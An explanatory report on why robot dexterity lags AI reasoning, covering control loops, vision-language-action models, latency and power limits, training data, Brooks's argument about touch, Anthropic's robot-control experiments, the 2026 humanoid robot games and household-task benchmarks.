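### From camera image to motor command

Suppose a robot has to take a match out of a box and light it. Until it finishes, its software repeats a cycle of sensing, estimating, choosing, moving and correcting. Engineers call this cycle a control loop.

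Cameras record the scene, and sensors measure the angle of each joint. Some robots also have force sensors in the wrist or fingers. None of these readings gives the position of the match directly. The software has to estimate it, along with anything else that affects the next movement, such as whether the box will slide when a finger touches it. The robot's own fingers often block the camera's view just before they close on the match, and no single image shows weight or friction.

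The software then chooses an action, such as lowering the fingertips by two centimetres and closing them. Another layer calculates the force each motor must produce, which changes constantly because the arm's weight pulls differently in every position. In a humanoid, motion-control software sends decisions to the joints hundreds to thousands of times per second, according to *How frontier AI models could leapfrog* by the Substack writer ameliakmichael.

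Small errors matter most when the fingers make contact. Fingertips two millimetres too low push the box away, and a grip slightly too weak lets the match slip. The software has to detect the slip and tighten the grip before the match falls, and an object in free fall drops one centimetre in about 45 milliseconds.

Engineers usually give the fast and slow parts of controlling a robot to different programs. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes this arrangement in a drone. Low-level software called a flight controller commands the motors and keeps the drone level without input from the pilot. The pilot, or a program in the pilot's place, only decides where to fly. Strong reasoning improves those decisions, but it doesn't help if the low-level software can't carry them out.

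### Moravec's paradox

The idea behind Moravec's flooded landscape is now called Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find hard have often been easy to program, while tasks a small child does without thinking, such as picking up a toy, have been very hard to program.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with effort, and wrongly conclude from this that it is inherently difficult.

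The success of language models suggests another explanation, that movement is hard for machines largely because nobody has recorded the right examples. People have written down a great deal of mathematics and programming, but hardly anyone can describe how hard they squeeze a match.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If movement requires machinery that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to refine, engineers may need a long time to reproduce it. If robots mainly lack recorded examples, a few companies with enough money could collect them within years. The paradox is also only a pattern, and it can stop holding for a particular skill. Recognizing objects in photographs was a standard example of something children could do and computers could not, until programs learned it from millions of labelled pictures.

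### How a vision-language-action model works

Many developers now hope to repeat that success with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Typically, a vision-language model trained on pictures and text interprets the instruction and identifies the objects, and a second part, trained to control robots, then produces the movements. For a simple arm, seven numbers can describe each movement: three to shift the hand, three to turn it and one to open or close the gripper.

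Developers often train the model on recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Each recording pairs what the cameras showed with what the operator made the robot do. In the simplest version, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of

(model's movement − operator's movement)²

over all the recorded moments. The result can handle things that are hard to describe with rules, such as a towel, which can crumple in countless ways. But if a small error takes the robot into a situation that no operator recorded, the model has no example to imitate, and its next movement may be worse.

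The language part is often much smaller than a leading chatbot. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini Robotics pairs a vision-language model with a smaller action model and still needs training specific to robots. According to ameliakmichael, these language parts are already good enough for their job. Once a model can reliably find the cup on the table, understanding language better doesn't necessarily help the robot pick it up, so a new language model that sets records in mathematics usually changes little in robotics.

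### Delay, batteries and on-board processors

LineShine has more than enough computing power for models of this size, but it is in Shenzhen, so robots elsewhere would have to reach it over a network. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes roughly 83 commands per second, or one every 12 milliseconds, so the round trip alone would use up most of the time between commands.

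A rough calculation shows how much delay a standing robot can tolerate. It behaves somewhat like an upside-down pendulum. If it starts at rest with a slight lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t / √(l/g)),

where l is the height of its centre of mass above the ankles and g is the acceleration of gravity. With l at one metre, √(l/g) is about 0.32 seconds. The formula holds only for fairly small angles.

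| Time without a correction | Lean, starting from 1° |
|---|---|
| 0.012 seconds | 1.0° |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.05° |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.5° |
| 1 second | 11.5° |
| 2.5 seconds | The robot has fallen |

A steady network delay of a tenth of a second looks manageable by this measure, though a connection that drops out for two seconds would be disastrous. The language model itself adds a much longer delay. Berman and colleagues found that current models issue only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. More reasoning lengthens the delay, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn with a high reasoning setting.

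A computer inside the robot doesn't need a network, but it has to run on the robot's battery. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, so a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a plausible size for a humanoid, would run it for about a sixth of a second. At LineShine's efficiency, a 100-watt on-board computer could do about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 1/200 of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Chips that use low-precision numbers do much more per watt, so the real gap is smaller. But if the motors draw 500 watts, adding a 100-watt computer still shortens a four-hour shift by 40 minutes.

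Memory speed also limits the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. To run the whole model for each of 83 commands per second, the processor has to read about 1.2 trillion bytes per second. A trillion-parameter model used the same way would need 166 trillion bytes per second, about 20 times what the fast memory of a whole LineShine node delivers. Designers avoid this by running the large part of a model less often than the small part that moves the joints, or by having the model output several movements at once.

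### Epoch AI's comparison of training compute

Epoch AI found that robot developers were not using all the training compute they could get. In August 2025, developers typically trained the largest manipulation models, which control grasping and moving objects, with about 1% of the compute used for the largest AI models in other fields. If computing power still set the pace of robotics, as Moravec thought it did, they should be using all the compute they can get.

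To get this figure, Epoch AI collected 26 models that had performed a manipulation task in the real world and estimated how much compute had gone into each. It then fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest when released and compared it with a similar trend for frontier models. Compute for the manipulation models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, slightly slower than for frontier models, so the gap was not closing.

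The 1% figure overstates the compute used for robot training, because it includes all the compute used to train the language and vision parts of a robot model. In the ten cases where Epoch AI looked at robot training separately, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 used the most, at about 10^23 FLOP, which is about 1/5,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from companies that also train much larger models. These companies evidently have the compute to train their robot systems on a larger scale, and Epoch AI infers that they don't because it would not help enough under current conditions. It suspects that progress is limited by a shortage of robot data and possibly by the robots' hardware.

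The inference is reasonable but not certain. Epoch AI could not estimate the compute of most robot models to within a factor of about 30, so it left out many, including Gemini Robotics. It also left out the compute used to generate artificial training data. Companies may also keep their models small partly because the models have to run on a robot, which would reduce training compute too. If so, computing power would still be a limit, but on the robot rather than in the data centre.

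### Movement data

Language models could be trained on text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable record of movements existed. According to Epoch AI, a presentation at a 2024 robotics conference stressed that the largest public robot datasets were much smaller than the training data of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

Teleoperation produces good data slowly. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted in Rodney Brooks's essay on dexterity, describes the usual procedure. An operator controls the robot by moving a second copy of it by hand, or by using a headset and handheld controllers, and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Three hundred repetitions of 20 seconds yield 100 minutes of data for one activity.

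Video is far more plentiful. In 2025 Figure announced it would train its humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks, and Tesla began sending out workers with five cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks. But video doesn't contain the motor commands a robot needs, and it shows force only indirectly. ameliakmichael notes that laboratories generally still mix video with teleoperation. Figure has reported training a robot to navigate from human video alone, but the software that moved its body came from teleoperation and simulation.

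Simulation can give robots endless practice, and Nvidia has used simulated and other artificial data to train its robot models. Simulation works less well for delicate contact because friction is hard to simulate accurately.

The strongest evidence that more data would solve the problem comes from Generalist AI, a company with a product to sell. It claims to have found scaling laws for robots, using 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 46 years of one person's waking life. If the claim is right, it is very important, because companies could make robots more dexterous by paying for more data. At an assumed $50 an hour for an operator and equipment, 270,000 hours would cost $13.5 million, a small fraction of what a leading language model costs to train.

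It needs confirmation from people outside the company. In 2026 ameliakmichael wrote that no standard scaling laws for robotics existed yet. In a convincing test, other researchers would train models of several sizes on the same data, then try them with objects and in rooms that were not in that data. The choice of measure also matters, because a model can get steadily better at predicting an operator's movements on average without getting much better at the few hundredths of a second in which a grip holds or fails.

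### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he writes that humanoid makers promise robots that can step into existing manual jobs without any change to the workplace. To do this, the robots would need hands roughly as capable as a person's. Brooks calls the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

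The companies expect to get dexterity by training on large amounts of data, since that worked for speech, images and text. Brooks answers that in all three cases engineers had first worked out how to prepare the data:

- Speech programs usually work on sound that other software has cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separated into frequencies. The methods came from telephone engineers, who had studied which parts of a signal people need in order to understand speech.
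- Image programs arrange the pixels in a grid and look for the same small patterns everywhere in it. This design goes back to research on the visual system of cats and monkeys.
- Language models receive text as word pieces, about 50,000 of them for English. GPT-3 turns each piece into 12,288 numbers that reflect how similar it is to others.

All this preparation relied on technology for recording sounds, pictures and words and delivering them to people somewhere else. No such technology exists for touch. Nobody can record what a hand feels as it ties a knot and play it back to another hand, so engineers don't know which measurements a learning program would need.

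Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets and takes about four times as long.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. Video records none of these signals, and a typical teleoperator feels very little of what the robot touches.

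Brooks thinks current methods may learn the wrong thing even with the right data. They produce a policy, a rule that turns the latest sensor readings into the next movement. People sometimes seem to follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. Brooks concludes that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use.

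The videos support him less well than he suggests. With numb fingertips, the woman still lit the match in about half a minute, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. A cheap robot that took four times as long as a person could still be worth buying if it worked all night. If a teleoperator who feels nothing can do a job through a robot, the camera images contain enough information for that job. Holson gives the example of folding towels, which needs only pinching, pulling and a precision of one to three centimetres. Putting a small connector into a socket that nobody can see would be much harder to do this way.

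His three historical cases are suggestive, but they can't show that every new kind of data needs decades of preparation. Many newer image programs work without a built-in search for the same pattern in every part of an image, so a large amount of training can replace some of the engineering.

Researchers are also starting to record touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. An operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away, moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces at their joints, while sensors on the robot hand record contact. Brooks considers this a step forward, though still far from the full human sense of touch. His case is therefore strongest against plans to rely on video alone. He also has a commercial interest, which he openly acknowledges. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who expected humanoids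 to replace such machines.

### Hands and motors

Better data would not improve the hand itself. The gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s, and Brooks writes that it is still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks thinks none are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work. A finger has to fit its motors or tendons, gears and sensors into a small space and survive thousands of collisions a day.

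Motors are unlikely to improve the way chips did. Engineers could keep shrinking transistors because a smaller one can represent the same information, but a motor that lifts ten kilograms has to produce the same force whatever its design. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually make them four times cheaper. Cotra's forecast, by comparison, allowed for a millionfold fall in the price of computation. Brooks's figure covers only the savings from smaller machines. Mass production could lower prices further, but factories can't mass-produce cheap robot hands until somebody has designed one that lasts.

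### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how far language models can get with existing robots. Eight Anthropic employees with little experience of robots spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. They worked in two randomly assigned teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team started with the manufacturer's controller, then had to write its own control program, and finally get the robot to find and fetch the ball by itself.

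The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team abandoned the easiest method because of wrong information online, and the organizers eventually gave it a hint. Yet that team was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. Claude also could not prevent a simple human mistake. Its team told the robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organizer had to grab the robot.

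Neither robot fetched the ball by itself. The experiment shows that AI can help beginners with a robot, but it does not reliably measure how much, because it involved only two teams, lasted one day and relied on volunteers who used Claude every day at work.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, returned to the tasks in June 2026, this time with Claude Opus 4.7 working largely without people. Benzinga's *Anthropic fetch Claude operates robots faster than humans* reports that the model matched or beat both human teams on the tasks tested and wrote far less code than the team that had used Claude. But it could not push the ball back to the start because it did not control the robot's motion accurately enough. Anthropic said that language models were far from solving robotics and that none of the tasks involved low-level motor control.

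Berman and colleagues tested low-level control in July 2026 by giving twelve language models different robot bodies, mostly in simulation, and different ways to control them. For legged robots, they paused the simulation while a model generated its answer, so slow answers did not count against it. The results varied greatly with the method of control.

| What the model controlled | Result |
|---|---|
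| The joints of a humanoid, directly or through a program it wrote | No model ever got the robot to stand up |
| The joints of a four-legged robot, through a program it wrote | The best models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Each movement of an arm's hand | 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
| The same arm, with a cursor that reported objects and distances | 32% for Claude Mythos Preview on ten tasks, compared with 6% without the cursor |
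| Speed and direction, with a trained controller moving the legs | A top score of 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| The commands of a VLA, which it could accept, change or replace | Far better than moving the arm directly, but worse than the VLA alone |

Supervision by a strong reasoner thus made a working VLA perform worse. Mythos Preview did worse here than two older Claude models because it overruled the VLA too often. It was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, where it was the only model that succeeded in a significant share of attempts, though 36 attempts per model is weak evidence.

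Extra reasoning had little effect on most results. It made newer models worse at some of the simplest control problems, possibly because they overcomplicated their solutions. Mythos Preview was an exception in navigation, where its score rose from 40 at a low reasoning setting to 54 at the highest.

The failures had more to do with keeping track of space. A compass reading helped every model tested in navigation, while most added images helped little. In trials with a real four-legged robot, Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, classed it as out of the way and walked the robot into it. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors using vision alone.

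The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes similar results from another group, which had language models write control programs for seven manipulation tasks. The models depended heavily on functions that people had designed for them. The researchers narrowed the gap by having the models write several programs in parallel, correct their own errors and save useful code.

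Developers have since replaced the models used in these tests, and progress was quick. On Berman and colleagues' combined scale, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Mythos Preview, released less than a year later, scored 0.389. The models' low-level control improved less consistently than their ability to use other programs.

### Whether frontier models could leapfrog robotics

The argument that robotics could suddenly catch up starts from this ability to use other programs. A version by ameliakmichael, also published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), holds that a sufficiently capable general model might bypass the slow collection of robot data. It might make the high-level decisions itself and call on a VLA for the movements. It might write simulations accurate enough to train robots with little or no real-world practice,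 or infer people's movements and forces from existing videos. It might also invent a better way to train robots. If any of these worked, forecasts that extend the current trend in robot data would be much too slow.

Epoch AI's comparison makes this more plausible. If better data or methods made more training worthwhile, companies could use machines they already have to increase the compute for robot models a hundredfold. At the past growth rate of 4.5 times a year, a hundredfold increase would take about three years.

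The same author gives good reasons for doubt. Robots may need information that nobody has recorded and that intelligence alone cannot infer, and collecting it takes time. A model can write the equations for friction, but somebody still has to measure how a wet plate slides against a rubber fingertip. AI systems that write software have been useful in many fields but have not yet dramatically sped up robotics. The current approach may also succeed first, making a leap unnecessary.

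In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Isola (2026) expects language models to become competent at using robots soon. He wrote in September that the old objections about delay, spatial understanding and physical intuition were "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Fable and Astra. He bases this on recent demonstrations, and acknowledges that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, respond slowly and may be less reliable.

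His main point is that the ability could spread quickly. Today engineers adapt the software to each type of robot, which is slow, deliberate work. A language model in a data centre could operate any connected machine whose sensors and motors it can access, from a factory arm to a car, and one update to the model could improve them all overnight. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs are already testing models on a flying drone that has to find and follow a target, in a benchmark called Drone-Bench. Drones and cars suit this approach because their own controllers already handle the fast control. It would help much less with jobs that need fingers, because a software update can't give a two-fingered gripper a sense of touch.

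## What robots can and cannot do in late 2026

In August 2026 a humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres almost a second faster than any person has. Ten days earlier, most of the humanoids attempting a firefighting drill there had failed to finish it. The table compares these and other robot results with human ones.

| Task | Robot result | Human reference | Conditions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
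| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s, world record | Marked track, padded barrier at the finish | Unclear |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43 s, world record | Marked track | Full |
| Half-marathon | 50:26 | 57:20, world record | Road race in Beijing | Autonomous navigation |
| Drone racing | 15 wins in 25 races | Three champion pilots | Fixed indoor course | Full |
| Firefighting drill | 3 of 12 teams finished | Firefighters work faster | Real fire station, rain | Not reported |
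| Household tasks | 48.2% completed | Time limit based on people steering the same robot | Simulation only | Full |
| Sorting packages | About 95% accuracy | Average worker is four times faster | One conveyor, few package types | Full |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% success | Person is about 1.7 times faster | One type of item | Full, for 24 hours |
| Unloading boxes | Over 99% success | Robot appears faster | A worker positions the robot | Full while unloading |

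### Running and jumping

Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, set its time of 8.64 seconds in the last event of the second World Humanoid Robot Games, after running 9.39 seconds at the opening ceremony and 8.86 seconds three days later. The Games drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that the robot also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds and cleared 3.4 metres in the high jump from a standing start. The human high-jump record, set with a run-up, is 2.45 metres.

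Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* includes the 1,500 metres among the human marks that robots have beaten. It notes that the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions, so the human records still stand. This matters little for a forecast about robots, because a two-legged machine can now outrun the fastest person.

Robots can also run longer races. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a humanoid from the phone maker Honor won the Beijing half-marathon in April in 50 minutes 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres per hour over 21.1 kilometres. Global Times (2026) calls the result a "net time" but does not explain what the organizers subtracted.

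Sources disagree about how fast robots ran at the first Games, in 2025. Euronews' *В Пекине завершились первые игры роботов-гуманоидов* (2025) reported that Tiangong won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, but Global Times gives the best time as "over 12 seconds". They might refer to different classes, since the 2026 Games had a separate final for large robots, but neither names a class for 2025. A mistake seems more likely. The 2026 winning time of 8.64 seconds is 12.86 seconds less than 21.50, so Global Times may have printed the improvement as the 2025 time. The slower figure also fits the 400 metres that year, which a Unitree robot won in 88 seconds, according to Popa, an average of 22 seconds per 100 metres. If 21.50 is right, the winning speed rose about 2.5-fold in a year.

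Part of the gain came from building robots for running. Popa reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres. If the robot takes as many steps per second as before and swings its legs through the same angle, legs 10.5% longer make it 10.5% faster, which would cut a ten-second run to about nine seconds. The robots also ran on a course known in advance. Sprinting in a marked lane requires powerful motors and excellent balance, but the robot doesn't have to identify objects or decide what to do next.

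It is unclear how much of the sprint the robot controlled by itself. People steered many of the robots at the 2025 Games by remote control. The 2026 rules required full autonomy in all track events except, in Xinhua's words, "the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles", which could mean two hurdles races or the 100-metre sprint and one hurdles race.

ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra hit a padded barrier at the finish of its 8.86-second run and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. A robot moving at 11.3 metres per second that brakes at half the acceleration of gravity needs about 13 metres and 2.3 seconds to stop, and it must stay balanced throughout. Dennis Hong, a professor of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone, but thought it was more important and more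 difficult for robots to stop safely, recognize unexpected obstacles and continue working after a mistake.

Drone racing is a better test of skill against people, because the machine and the pilot fly the same course at the same time. In a study published in *Nature* in 2023, Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots using only its onboard camera, sensors and computer. But it had trained for that course and had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do if the drone still works. Swift was therefore superhuman only at a narrow task, and by a modest margin.

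### Hotel rooms, laundry and a fire

Twenty-one of the 51 events at the Beijing Games imitated jobs. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a household event in which 38 teams competed in an apartment for up to 300 points. Robots could earn 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. During the chores, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then resume. Robots lost points for collisions and dropped items.

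In the hotel event, each robot had 30 minutes to take luggage to a room, restock towels and water, remove the dirty linen and make the bed. The corridors were narrow, a loaded trolley is hard to balance, and sheets change shape as the robot pulls them. In a restaurant event, robots had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points for being off by more than one minute. A separate competition for robot hands included picking up beans with tweezers and connecting flexible cables.

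The organizers evidently expected many robots to need help. In the hotel event, remote-controlled runs counted half as much as autonomous ones. In the household event, a single human intervention made the whole run count as remote-controlled, which limited even a perfect performance to 150 points. A high ranking therefore doesn't prove that a robot worked alone, although the scoring gives teams a strong reason to avoid human help.

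X-Humanoid's four types of robot share a software platform, but the company used different bodies for sprinting and for housework. For housework it used TianYi 2.0, a wheeled robot whose torso moves up and down so that it can reach both a towel rail and the floor. People's Daily, as quoted by ETV Bharat, wrote during the Games that housekeeper and caregiver robots were "still in the pilot and validation phase".

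The clearest results come from the firefighting event, held at a real fire station. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that robots had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, find and close three valves, and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams that competed on the Sunday finished. The Tiangong team's robot completed only one of the three tasks.

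Rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognize objects. The UniX AI robot, which did finish, needed two attempts to align its hand with the extinguisher and moved more slowly than firefighters. Its team had programmed it to try up to three times and to stop once it saw white smoke. That is a sensible way to recover from an error, but it relied on people anticipating the error.

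A success rate of one in four is not hopeless for a first attempt at a new and fairly realistic event, especially since robots ran more than twice as fast in 2026 as the year before. But engineers can lower race times steadily by improving one machine, whereas an emergency robot fails if a single obstacle stops it or if it can't find the valve, however fast it runs.

### The AI Index figures of 12% and 89.4%

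The most widely repeated statistic about household robots is a 12% success rate on "real household tasks", claimed in the highlights of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI. The highlights compare this with 89.4% on a simulated test called RLBench. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the 12% figure and gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples of the tasks. A reader would naturally conclude that robots had tried these chores in people's homes.

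Both figures come from simulations. The robotics section of the AI Index traces the 12% to the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which the winning team completed 12.4% of its attempts. BEHAVIOR's *Call for Participation* describes a simulation benchmark of everyday activities that people most want robots to help with. The winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), describes 50 household tasks in photo-realistic simulation, so no physical robot took part.

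Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* reports that the winning system nearly solved some tasks and failed all ten attempts at others. The system's Q-score, which gives partial credit by averaging the share of a task's goals that the robot met, was 26%. The 12.4% counts only attempts that met every goal.

The 89.4% average success rate comes from *EquAct* (2025), which tested a robot-control model on 18 simulated RLBench tasks, such as opening a particular drawer. The model learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. With only ten, its average fell to about 60% or less. *EquAct* also includes experiments with a physical robot, but they don't count toward the 89.4%.

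Robots scored 89.4% on short tasks at a table and 12% on chores that took people several minutes and led from room to room, but both tests ran in simulation. The comparison is good evidence that long chores are much harder than short ones. It provides no evidence about how much a robot's performance drops outside the simulator, so the AI Index is mistaken to present the gap as one between controlled laboratories and unpredictable homes.

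### Simulated housework a year later

The 12% is also out of date. Although the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time, the winner completed 48.2% of its attempts. The second-place team, He, Ye and colleagues (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026), completed 41.2%.

The new tasks do not explain the improvement. In their own tests, He and colleagues completed 38.1% of attempts at the 50 tasks from 2025, while the 2025 winner had completed 11.2% in comparable tests. The comparison is imprecise because the tests used different versions of the simulator, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold rise under a stricter time limit.

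These systems had a lot of help, since each team could train on 200 human demonstrations of every task, or about 1,950 hours in all. The human reference is also easier to match than it sounds, because the people were steering the same simulated robot rather than doing the chore by hand. An average task took them almost six minutes.

A robot's performance still depends heavily on the chore. One system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but failed every time it tried to clean a patio. A buyer would care more about which chores a robot can do reliably than about its average success rate, since a household robot that fails at half of its chores is more useful if it always fails at the same ones.

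Tasks without demonstrations are much harder. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on 300 tasks in simulated kitchens. The best completed 43.0% of tasks that required a single skill, such as opening a door. On tasks that combined several skills, it completed 9.6% of those it had been trained on and 4.4% of those it had not. Chaining skills explains much of the drop from 43.0% to 9.6%, since three independent steps that each succeed 43% of the time would all succeed only about 8% of the time. The further drop to 4.4% reflects the difficulty of a new combination. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

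One way to handle unfamiliar tasks is to let a strong general model control the robot. In the 2026 challenge, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*) let GPT-6 Astra practise on training versions of a task, save notes and then control the whole attempt through a few commands for looking and moving. On 14 tasks where their vision-language-action model was weak, Astra met 63.9% of the goals on average, compared with 10.8% for their model.

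This is better than the results Anthropic got when its language models supervised a working robot model, and it supports the view that general models could help robotics leap forward. But the team chose tasks on which its own model did badly, and short interventions by Astra produced no clear gain. The simulation also paused whenever Astra was thinking. An attempt took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. Astra could measure positions from depth images accurate to about a millionth of a metre, far better than a camera on a real robot. The result shows that a language model can work out how to do some difficult chores, but not yet that it can do them in a real kitchen, where events don't pause while it thinks.

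### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

The best overview of physical robots is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which Epoch AI published in February. It rates how well the best available robot of any shape performs each of 14 tasks without human control. It excludes most industrial robots, which repeat movements an engineer has programmed.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research: only fragments shown | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
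| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |

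All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks. Rivière and Denain explain that robots can navigate successfully despite small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking succeeds because the company can arrange the building to suit the robot and keep it that way.

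A good demonstration can leave out much of a task. In the closest attempt at the furniture task, a robot at Berkeley held wooden planks in position while a person put in all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and one plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC. In a more accessible setup, one robot inserted four kinds of connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, which suggests that a single difficult movement can become routine in a factory.

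Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people at handling objects. Rivière and Denain consider this a smaller problem than it seems, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and so needs only 40% of a person's speed to match their output in an eight-hour day. Figure's package-sorting humanoid, at about a quarter of human speed, would do five hours of a person's work in 20 hours. That could be enough if the robot is cheap, but few restaurants would accept a robot cook that takes four times as long as a person.

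Only Stretch, Boston Dynamics' machine for unloading boxes, appeared to handle objects faster than people. Amazon's Vulcan, which moves varied goods in and out of storage compartments, came close to human speed. Neither looks like a person or can do the other's job. By this assessment, the robots were far from generally superhuman at physical work.

Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, rooms and tasks it has not trained on. A robot from Physical Intelligence put a key into a lock and turned it, but nobody showed it opening a different lock. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across a set of such challenges, most of which required less than nine hours of new training data each. If other tasks require similarly little data, limited transfer may be less of an obstacle in a factory, where someone can spend nine hours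 teaching a robot a job it will do for years. It is a serious obstacle in a home, where the owner buys new pans and moves the furniture.

These ratings may also soon be out of date. The roboticist who devised the challenges expected some of them, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence had solved these tasks with vision alone, after people demonstrated each task hundreds of times. This counts against Brooks's claim that dexterity depends on touch, at least when it is acceptable for robots to work slowly and fail about half the time.

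### Homes the robots had never seen

Physical Intelligence has the best results in unfamiliar homes, though they come from the company's own trials. It trained a model called π0.5 on data from around 104 homes and had it tidy bedrooms in other homes. The robot put things away, moved clothes into a laundry basket and made the bed. It did almost as well as a comparison model that had trained in the test homes. However, it often needed more than one try, and the company sped up some of the videos by as much as ten times.

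In a new home, a later model, π0.6, folded 50 items it had never handled before. The company reports 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. At those rates, a basket with 20 T-shirts and four pairs of jeans would leave about two items for a person to fold. Most people would probably accept that, but they might be less patient with an inside-out T-shirt, which takes the robot about 20 times as long as it takes a person.

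Laundry is a forgiving test because a badly folded shirt does no harm and the robot can try again. Rivière and Denain find less evidence that kitchen skills transfer to new homes. Physical Intelligence says some of its cleaning demonstrations took place in new homes, but it does not say this about washing a greasy pan. Nobody had tested how well the robots cope with dried food or a nearly full dishwasher. A robot can recognize the sink in a new kitchen and still not scrub a pan for long enough.

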